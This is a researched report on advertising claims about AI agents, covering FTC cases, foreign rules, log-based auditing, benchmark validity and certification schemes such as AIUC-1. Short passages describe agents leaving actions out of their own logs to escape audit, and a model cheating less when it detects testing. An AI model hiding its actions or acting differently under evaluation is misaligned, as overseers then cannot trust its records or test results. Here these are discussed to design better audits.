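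The FTC judges an advertisement by its effect on a reasonable member of the audience. It would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so the seller of an agent can presumably assume more knowledge when writing for a bank's security team than for shop owners. If reasonable readers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Accurate details further down the page may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

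### Four phrases from agent advertising

"Replaces your support staff" is the easiest of the four phrases to test. It is an objective claim that compares the agent with people, so the seller should already have made that comparison. The seller could give the same 500 refund requests to the agent and to experienced staff, and count the mistakes each made.

Like "tests prove," "audited" tells readers what kind of evidence exists. At a minimum, an audit must have taken place before the advertisement appeared. The scope of the audit is a harder problem. If an accountant examined only the seller's data storage, but shop owners reasonably take "audited" to cover refund decisions, the seller could be liable for the claim about refund decisions. Citing ISO/IEC's broad definition of an audit wouldn't protect the seller, because few shop owners have read it. The FTC might need a survey to establish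 what shop owners think "audited" means.

The FTC presumes that safety matters to buyers, so it wouldn't have to prove that "safe" influenced anyone's decision. Its guide for small businesses, reposted as FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, says that health and safety claims usually need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It isn't clear that the FTC would apply this standard to an agent that can lose money but can't injure anyone. If it did, a seller that writes only "safe" would leave the FTC to decide what the agent was supposed to be safe against. That could include fraudulent customers, software faults or leaks of personal data, so the seller would be wise to have tested the agent against all three.

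"Enterprise-grade" is the closest to puffery. No measurement would show whether an agent is enterprise-grade, and a seller could argue that buyers don't read the phrase as a factual claim. That argument is weaker if the phrase appears above certification badges or an uptime figure, because a reader may then take it as a summary of that evidence.

So the vaguest of these phrases needs the least evidence. A cautious lawyer might advise a seller to replace "pays 95% of refunds correctly" with "enterprise-grade", which would reduce the seller's legal risk but tell the buyer less.

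### Three FTC cases

The FTC's cases against DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI show how it responds when a company lacks evidence for its claims. All three cases were settled, so the second column lists the FTC's allegations rather than a court's findings.

| Company and claim | What the FTC said was missing or wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay: a "robot lawyer" that could substitute for a human one | No tests against the standard of a human lawyer | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no such claims without evidence |
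| Workado: 98% accuracy in detecting AI-written text | A model suited only to academic writing; 53% accuracy on general text | No accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence |
| Air AI: agents that replace staff, large earnings and guaranteed refunds | An agent that often failed at basic tasks; profits and refunds that often never came | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; $50,000 to pay; a ban on selling business opportunities |

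According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer when it wrote legal documents or gave advice, and it hired no lawyers to check the quality of the results. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC explained in letters to public commenters that the order covers unsupported claims about any professional service, including accounting.

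Workado had an accuracy figure but advertised it with the wrong scope. It claimed more than 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). It also said it had trained its detector on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the training material consisted only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT (Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025)). The 53% figure comes from independent tests on general-purpose text, and the National Law Review quotes the FTC's comment that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A seller that tested its refund agent only in clothes shops and then advertised the results as valid for "any business" would be making the same mistake.

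The FTC finalized the Workado order in August 2025. Workado may advertise accuracy again once it has competent and reliable evidence, but the FTC hasn't published a general test that a detector, or an agent, must pass.

Air AI is the most relevant case, because the company sold agents to small businesses. It advertised a telephone agent, sometimes called Odin, that could act on its own across more than 5,000 applications and do a sales representative's job "without having to be trained, managed, or motivated". DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) quotes these claims from the complaint. It also reports that, according to the FTC, Odin often couldn't place a call, schedule an appointment or take down an email address, and that to get it working at all, customers had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask. DLA Piper suggests this may be the first consumer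 protection case to allege deception about AI agents or about replacing employees.

But much of the case had little to do with agents. The FTC alleged that Air AI promised buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and guaranteed refunds that it rarely paid. Some customers lost as much as $250,000. These promises would have been deceptive whatever Air AI was selling, so the case is limited evidence of how the FTC would treat an ordinary software company that overstated its agent's abilities.

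The $18 million judgment in the FTC's settlement with Air AI, announced in March 2026, is also misleading. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay, and they had to hand over $50,000. CFO Dive reports that customers had lost roughly $19 million in total, so the payment is about a quarter of a cent per dollar lost. The ban on selling business opportunities probably matters more to the owners than the money.

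Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In late 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had opposed the order from the start, arguing that a company shouldn't be punished because other people might misuse a tool with many uses. Julia Solomon Ensor, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told CFO Dive that the reversal was "not a free pass for false or deceptive claims". The Air AI settlement a few months later supports her view.

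### The 2026 investigation

In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an investigation into much larger AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over the potential risk of their technology to consumers. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations but declined to comment further (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)).

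The latest reported step came on 26 October, when a spokesperson told Axios that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had also received demands, but the spokesperson didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Most of the other details come from journalists. An unnamed source told Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the investigation also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates the safety of AI models. If so, METR may have to answer questions alongside the companies whose models it evaluates.

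The subpoenas are a way to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and are not accusations. The reported request for marketing materials is the most relevant detail for trust claims, because FTC staff could use those materials and the incident records to compare what a company wrote about safety with what it knew at the time. The courts may consider this question first, because a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

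Ferguson, the FTC chair, has also indicated what evidence the agency may want, saying at a conference in September that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, concludes that companies will in practice need logs of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits the company enforced. One remark is weak support for such a detailed conclusion, but a seller with these logs would find it much easier to substantiate a claim that its agent never exceeds a refund limit.

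### Britain, New Zealand and the European Union

In August 2026, Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, published guidance on advertisements for AI assistants. *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* tells companies to hold evidence for any objective claim about what their product can do. General promises of "productivity" may not need evidence, because the ASA may treat them as puffery or opinion. As a comparison, the guidance cites a car insurer that was allowed to say its policy "really solves your problems".

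The ASA regulates advertisements and can't judge how the AI product behaves. If the refund agent overpaid hundreds of customers, the ASA could act only against an advertisement that had promised something different. It is stricter about claims that AI can replace skilled people, and recommends that advertisers avoid implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist.

Most sellers of agents build on another company's language model. Under the ASA's earlier advice, *AI as a marketing term*, a seller can't excuse a misleading claim by blaming that company or by saying it doesn't know how to test the technology. The ASA also warns that a claim is likely to mislead if it is true only for certain users or circumstances and the advertisement doesn't make that clear.

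Under New Zealand's Fair Trading Act, a company breaks the law if it makes a claim without reasonable grounds, even if the claim is true (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commerce Commission applied the Act to AI in guidance released on 18 November 2026. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the guidance tells companies not to overstate what their AI can do and to keep records that support their claims. It also warns that AI output alone is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true. This warning is mainly about advertising copy written by chatbots, but it should also concern a seller whose only evidence for its agent is another AI model's verdict. A business can be fined up to NZ$600,000 for each breach.

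The guidance also matters to buyers, because a shop can be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, such as when the refund agent promises a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. So the shop owner has good reason to ask for the seller's evidence before signing a contract.

The European Union comes closest to a rule about particular trust claims. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 blacklists practices that are always illegal, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they misled anyone. These include displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation, and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product. The EU has since added its ban on home-made sustainability labels to the same list.

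The blacklist also covers a seller that won approval but no longer complies with its terms, so it could apply to configuration drift. For example, if a certification body approved version 4.2 of the refund agent on condition that the seller report any new payment tool, and the seller added one without reporting it, the seller couldn't lawfully keep advertising the approval to consumers.

The directive protects consumers, but a shop that buys a refund agent is a business. Some member states extend parts of the protection to businesses, and a separate directive prohibits misleading advertising aimed at them, but it has no blacklist. "Audited" and "reviewed" are also hard to fit into the first directive's blacklist, because a seller that says experts audited or reviewed its agent hasn't claimed that they approved it.

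### Why these rules don't define "reviewed"

Regulators usually apply these rules after buyers have lost money. The FTC says Air AI's deceptive marketing had begun by February 2023. It sued the company in August 2025 and settled in March 2026, when almost nothing was left to return to customers. The DoNotPay settlement, which the FTC first announced in 2024, required the company to notify people who had subscribed as early as 2021.

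Regulators also judge each claim separately, by the evidence behind it and the impression it creates. One seller might call its refund agent "reviewed" after two of its engineers spent an afternoon reading the code. Another might use the same word after an outside laboratory spent a month trying to trick its agent into paying false refund claims. Both would be telling the truth, and neither would have to show a shop owner its evidence.

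The FTC could challenge the first seller if buyers reasonably expected more than an afternoon's reading. It would need to establish what buyers expect, and they may well expect different things because the word has no agreed meaning. Even if the FTC won, its order would bind only that seller. Other sellers would learn that an afternoon was too little, but not whether a week would have been enough.

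## What makes a claim about an AI agent checkable?

A seller can avoid the ambiguity of words like "reviewed" by stating in the claim how to test it. The claim would need the four parts that Zhao requires: a policy, a scope, records with named writers and a decision rule. The seller has to fix all four before anyone reads the records, because otherwise it could pick a month without mistakes.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

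An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy, and supported if they capture every action and each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

A seller with poor records can often truthfully say that it knows of no unapproved refunds. Under this rule, the seller receives only a grade of "undecidable" for that statement.

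The rule is harsh on agents that handle many refunds, because one unapproved refund in a million contradicts the claim just as one in ten does. Accountants ask whether small errors are material, and they test samples instead of every transaction. Zhao omits both practices. A seller could write a tolerance into the claim, such as "no more than one unapproved refund in 10,000", but a single exception would then no longer disprove it.

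### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao's main example is an invented firm whose AI agent summarises a folder of documents and emails them to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The claim sounds precise, but it specifies no policy, period, record or writer.

The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. The firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions to software, keeps the record.

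The new claim is narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, which can also leak secrets, and it lets a person approve several documents at once for one recipient. A customer who had read only the old claim would probably have expected more on both points.

The verdict depends on three logs, one written by the agent, one by the authorisation server, and one by the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. Zhao considers five states of the evidence.

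Suppose the auditor has only the agent's settings, which show that the agent may email any address and that the firm has configured an approval step. The claim is undecidable, because settings show what an agent could do, not what it did. A product page that lists an approval feature is the same kind of evidence.

For an email sent on 4 March, the auditor has all three logs. The recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, match across them. The server recorded a person's approval four seconds before the gateway delivered the email. This email complied with P-7, but to confirm the claim about March, the auditor still needs the same match for every other email.

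On 6 March, the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission for the email. This one email contradicts the claim, even if a person approved it in the everyday sense, because P-7 requires a permission from the server and the only record of the confirmation comes from the agent's own interface. A draft internet standard from the IETF likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

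For another email, the agent's log shows no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Somebody may have approved the email, so the verdict is "undecidable". The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure. But "undecidable" sounds milder than "contradicted", so a firm with something to hide could benefit from losing records unless buyers treat the two verdicts alike.

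In the last state, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

### What agents add to an ordinary audit

Auditors of company accounts already check for missing transactions and for separate approvals. This is harder with AI agents because the agent often writes the only record of what it did and who approved it. Zhao therefore sets three conditions for supporting a claim.

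The auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that covers every relevant action. Comparing this record with the agent's log in both directions shows whether the logged actions happened and whether any are missing from the log. For card refunds, the payment provider's records can serve as this record. But if the refund agent can also issue store credit through the shop's own software, the payment provider's records won't show that credit. The claim would have to exclude store credit or name another record that covers it.

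The log must also tie the approval to the details that determine what the action does, which programmers call its arguments. If a log shows only that a staff member "approved a refund", a reader can't tell whether the agent showed that person $20 and then paid $200. The log should include the order, the amount and the account that receives the money. The IETF draft's minimum list for audit logs includes the action the agent requested but not these details.

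No record can show that the person understood what they approved. An employee who must approve 300 refunds a day may stop reading them, a problem known as automation bias. For this reason, Zhao prefers that people approve a defined batch, though this helps only if the batch is short enough to read.

The third condition is that a log must be complete as well as unaltered. A signature shows who produced the entries. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, exposes later changes if an outside party has saved a copy of the chain's state. Neither reveals an event the agent never recorded. Zhao cites a recent experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. A buyer who reads "tamper-proof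 logs" should therefore ask which records are written by something other than the agent.

### Why the agent's own log is never enough

Zhao proves that no reliable rule can support a claim unless these conditions hold. The proof uses two possible histories, or "worlds", that leave the same records.

In world 1, the refund agent pays two refunds, and a staff member approved both. In world 2, it pays the same two refunds and a third that nobody approved, and it leaves the third out of its log. The claim "a person approved every refund" is true in world 1 and false in world 2, but the agent's log is the same in both.

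Call a rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. A rule that reads only the agent's log must return the same verdict in both worlds, because it reads the same thing:

records(world 1) = records(world 2), so verdict(world 1) = verdict(world 2)

A sound rule can only return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1. Signing the log doesn't help, since the signature on the two entries is valid in both worlds. The payment provider's records would distinguish the two worlds, because they would show the third refund if it happened.

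The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent records that a person approved a refund, the records could be identical even if nobody approved it.

A claim is much easier to contradict than to support. For example, one refund in the payment provider's records with no matching approval in a complete approval log contradicts the claim that an agent issues refunds only with approval. To support that claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any violation.

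The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records but never invent any. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through their systems, and that the agent's team can't alter or forge those records. Finally, it assumes that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder, not from a colleague who borrowed the password.

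Some of these assumptions are generous. In the email example, other teams at the same firm run the authorisation server and the mail gateway, so a customer may not regard them as independent. A payment provider is a better witness because it is a separate company. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent could still, for example, find a way around the gateway.

A sound rule must also meet a stricter standard than accountants do, because it must never be wrong, while even an audit gives only reasonable assurance. An accountant might reasonably give a clean opinion on refund records that Zhao's rule would leave undecidable. The proof is still useful in practice because it shows which missing records can't be made up for by examining the existing ones more carefully.

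Nobody has yet shown that auditors can use the method well. Zhao did not test it but describes a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or whole logs, and measure how often auditors reached the right verdict and how long they took.

### Other common claims

The same method works for other claims that sellers make. The table gives four of Zhao's examples, somewhat simplified.

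| Claim | Evidence needed | What the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | The agent's log matched in both directions with an independent record | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, checked against records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
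| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers |
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Identifiers for the model, tools and controls in each run's record, matched with the documented ones | Whether documentation of the model covers the rest of the system |

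The row on following a policy has the most serious limitation for buyers. Records can show whether the refund agent stayed under $100, but somebody has to judge case by case whether it was right to believe a customer's parcel had arrived broken.

Laws that require logging don't ensure that a claim can be checked either. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The requirement will apply from December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

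### Claims that rest on tests

People can use logs to establish what an agent did in March. A shop owner deciding whether to buy the agent wants to know what it will do next month, and sellers usually offer test results as evidence of that.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, recommends asking exactly what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Whether they match depends partly on whether the claim concerns a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), or a construct, which is abstract (such as intelligence). A good arithmetic score is strong evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but weak evidence that it is intelligent.

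The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. It can show how well a model answers questions of that kind, but companies often cite it as evidence of "reasoning" in general, a conclusion that can be unsound even if the benchmark is good.

"Pays the correct amount" is a criterion for the refund agent, while "trustworthy" is a construct that might include accuracy, honesty, resistance to fraud and care with personal data. A seller that has tested only the amounts could truthfully advertise the agent's score on that test. To call the agent trustworthy, the seller would also need evidence on the other qualities and an argument that all these qualities together amount to trustworthiness.

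Even a narrow score can mean two things. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Suppose the refund agent makes no mistakes on 500 test requests, so its benchmark accuracy is 100%. Even if the requests were a random sample of real ones, an agent that gets 0.6% of refunds wrong would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. In a shop with 20,000 refunds a day, that agent would make 120 mistakes daily. If the seller wrote the test requests itself, the result is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones.

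Buyers should also ask how well a trivial method would have done. If 95% of the requests in a test deserve a refund, an agent that approves every request scores 95%. Zhao gives a real example from CatchBench, a benchmark that Zhao helped build. It tests tools that look for agents with more permissions than their tasks need. One set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every agent scored 0.601.

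The combined score also does not show how widely the rules' scores varied across the six data sources, from 0.411 to 0.961. On two of the sources, flagging everything scored slightly higher than the rules. On the source where the rules scored highest, a different rule that used only the order of items in the configuration scored a perfect 1.000. The rules' high score on that source therefore reflects how the data was built, and a seller who advertised that score would mislead buyers without stating anything false.

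When a model suspects it is being tested, its results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the error can go in either direction. In tentative work, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) found that adding one line about testing cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%. Hsu and Arnesen (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

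Evaluators don't yet agree on how to handle these problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### How a tested agent becomes an untested one

A test result also stops applying when the agent changes enough. Suppose an outside laboratory tests version 4.2 of the refund agent in October. The agent uses one language model and two tools, one for looking up orders and one for paying card refunds, and it can pay up to $100 without approval. In November, the seller makes three changes.

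| Change | What the October test no longer shows |
|---|---|
| A new language model | Whether the agent still rejects the false stories that the testers tried |
| A tool for issuing store credit | Whether customers can trick the agent into giving them credit |
| A higher limit, from $100 to $500 | How the agent handles larger requests, which give fraudsters more reason to try |

After these changes, the laboratory's evidence is about an agent that the seller no longer offers. The new agent isn't necessarily worse, and its model may well be better. The seller can still write, "A laboratory tested the configuration we used until 3 November." But if it writes "independently tested" beside the new version, it is making a claim that nobody has checked.

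The change to the limit is the easiest to overlook because it may be a single number on a settings page, and the seller might not give the agent a new version number. But it could matter more to the shop than the new model, since each successful fraud can now cost up to five times as much.

Other people can change the agent too. A shop might rewrite its return policy or give the agent access to another database. If the seller rents its language model from another company, that company might update the model but keep the same model name. A claim that identifies the agent only as "version 4.2" could then cover several different agents.

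To detect configuration drift, the seller could record identifiers for the model, the tools and the controls with every refund. An auditor could compare them with the configuration the laboratory tested and find the first refund that doesn't match. The claim would hold for the refunds before that one.

Requiring the deployed agent to match the tested one exactly is probably too strict, because correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions would break the match. Security certifiers have the same problem with patches. A sensible rule would require new tests for any change to the model, tools or permissions, and let the seller just document smaller changes. Changes to the written instructions are harder to classify, since one new sentence can alter how an agent treats every customer.

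Drift doesn't change whether a claim about the past is true. If version 4.2 paid no unapproved refund above $100 in October, that remains true whatever the seller does in November, but the claim becomes less informative about the agent on sale.

### What NIST's drafts cover

In the summer of 2026, NIST published two drafts that could help sellers write better claims. But both are voluntary, and neither defines terms such as "tested" or "audited" for advertisements.

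The July draft, NIST AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates for describing datasets and AI models. The basic template for models has eight main fields. Only one is compulsory, and it must contain enough information for a reader to determine whether a given model is the one the document describes. An auditor needs this information to detect a change of model. The field for evaluation results is optional, so a seller could follow the basic template without disclosing any tests.

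The draft is less helpful for agents because it covers only a model's architecture and parameters (the numbers it learned in training). It leaves out entire AI systems and even the filters that often come with a model. The refund agent's seller could document the language model perfectly without mentioning the payment tool, the $100 limit or the approval step. The seller could then change all three, and the document would still be accurate.

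Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, and that NIST has found no principled basis for including some components and excluding others. That justifies caution in a standard, but it leaves buyers of agents without a template for documenting the parts that affect them most. CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, has asked for more guidance on systems. Zhao suggested to NIST that documentation should at least identify what decides whether an action proposed by the model takes effect. In the refund agent, that would be the payment limit and the approval step.

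NIST plans to submit the finished draft to the American committee that contributes to international AI standards. If the international body takes it up, its members could still change it considerably.

The August draft, NIST AI 200-2, does cover agents. It offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A shop worried about fraud and a bank worried about personal data would therefore design different tests of the same agent.

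The risk consultant Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks welcomes this and reports that the draft warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. If every seller's agent had to pass a test on the same 500 refund requests, some sellers would train their agents on those 500.

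Two sellers could both follow NIST's framework and still produce results that nobody can compare. A shop owner who read "Evaluated using NIST's framework" would learn that the seller had followed a method, but not what the seller had tested or how well the agent did. Marks suggests asking what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what they didn't test. A seller that had used the framework properly should be able to answer all four questions.

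## Which graded schemes for AI exist already?

NIST's drafts give sellers methods to follow but no grade or mark to advertise. Several other organisations offer grades or marks for AI, but few suit an agent that a shop could buy. The most detailed scale is for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models, and the main certificate for agents has no grades.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, and it rises as they check more for themselves and rely less on what the company tells them. The paper's lead author works at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing.

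| Level | Time and access | What the auditors still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to versions of one system, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are true, and it is hiding nothing | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records and staff interviews | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
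| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

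At AAL-1, auditors test the system much as an outside programmer would, but with some privileges that customers lack, such as switching off the filters that block harmful requests. They could discover that the system writes working code for cyberattacks or that a basic safeguard fails, but they would miss an ability that only sophisticated testing reveals.

At AAL-2, auditors also rerun some of the company's own tests, read its records of release decisions, and ask staff how those decisions happen in practice. They check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but a sophisticated fraud could still succeed.

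An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does, and its certifications degrade automatically when something important changes. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors. AAL-4 is meant to work even against skilled, well-funded cheats, for example when checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, and testers would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering.

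Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, and that the two highest levels might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon.

The levels support different wording. In the paper's example for AAL-1, the auditors report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a dangerous ability. This wording resembles an accountant's negative conclusion after a review. In the example for AAL-2, the auditors state that they reproduced the company's test results and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. Accountants might object to the word "audit" for the lowest level, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

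As with audited accounts, the level of an audit doesn't indicate its result. A company could advertise "an AAL-3 audit" without mentioning that the audit found its safeguards very poor.

The levels also exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other people's models. Some sellers of agents are borderline cases, because the paper counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities, for instance by adding tool use. But a seller that connects a rented model to an order database and a payment system would probably be outside the scheme, and few small sellers could afford $300,000 anyway.

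A small seller that uses another company's model can't claim that company's level for its own product. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about the whole from an examination of one part. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that makes a long series of tool calls, and strong controls can make a risky model fairly safe. They also argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model it uses. A small seller can't arrange that audit, because only the developer can give auditors the access they need.

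### AIUC-1

The main scheme for agents themselves is AIUC-1, the certificate that Intercom's Fin holds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, writes the standard and issues the certificates. Recraft, a certified company, calls the result a "pass-or-fail signal".

ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, counts 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Some requirements are optional, and the detailed controls depend on what the agent can do.

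AIUC wrote its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The response includes an example close to the fictional refund agent, in which the risk is that an agent pays an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the settings that control which tools the agent can use, its transaction limits and its records of tool use. Independent testers would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions.

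Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control in that example. In AIUC's summary of its controls, review of high-risk outputs and ways for people to intervene are also optional. Two certified refund agents could therefore differ on whether a person approves large refunds, which is one of the first things a shop owner would want to know.

AIUC runs the technical tests, and an outside firm it has accredited assesses the seller's controls. Schellman was the first firm to be accredited. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the outside firm's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, says the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs. Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited assessor.

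An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. This schedule suits a changing product much better than the five-year term of a Common Criteria certificate, although an agent's configuration can still drift the day after a test. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for fixing the problem when an agent fails. Mindgard sells testing software, so it has an interest in making sellers nervous about these tests, but buyers should still ask what happens after a failure.

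AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Certificates issued before and after that revision can therefore have the same name but represent different requirements.

Certified companies often advertise how many tests were run. ElevenLabs reports 5,835, "demonstrating robustness for enterprise deployment", while KPMG reports more than 900 for its aIQ Capture platform, according to CFO Dive. The larger number isn't necessarily stronger evidence. Mindgard explains that such totals include many versions of the same attack, and that the value of the tests depends on whether they fit the agent's tools and permissions. KPMG also says that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, which is more useful than the count because it is a result.

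A pass-or-fail certificate doesn't rank its holders, which may be why several advertise that they were the first in their category to be certified. A buyer learns nothing about an agent's reliability from that. ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to be certified, and KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine said in November it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified.

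### Scope and conflicts of interest in AIUC-1

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard leaves too much of the scope to the seller. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. A seller could certify an agent that only looks up orders and let buyers assume the certificate also covers the one that pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

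In its response to the FSB, AIUC similarly advises banks to record the exact configuration that was assessed and the changes that would require a new assessment. It also warns that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a bank has configured an agent properly. The same warning applies to shops, but a shop owner who sees only a badge on a product page won't have read it.

The sources disagree about how many requirements a seller can meet with documents alone. Zeltser thinks documents may be enough for controls on safety and on effects on society, while Mindgard reports that the safety requirements include test attacks on the agent. AIUC's response supports Mindgard on safety, since it lists outside tests for harmful outputs and for actions beyond the agent's intended scope. Zeltser's point is stronger for effects on society, because CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a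 requirement to "implement *or document*" (emphasis added) guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

The most serious criticism concerns AIUC's many roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and has an insurance business that depends on certification. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC's team also helps the seller fix gaps in its controls before the tests. AIUC may then be judging work it helped to produce, which accountants' rules treat as a threat to independence.

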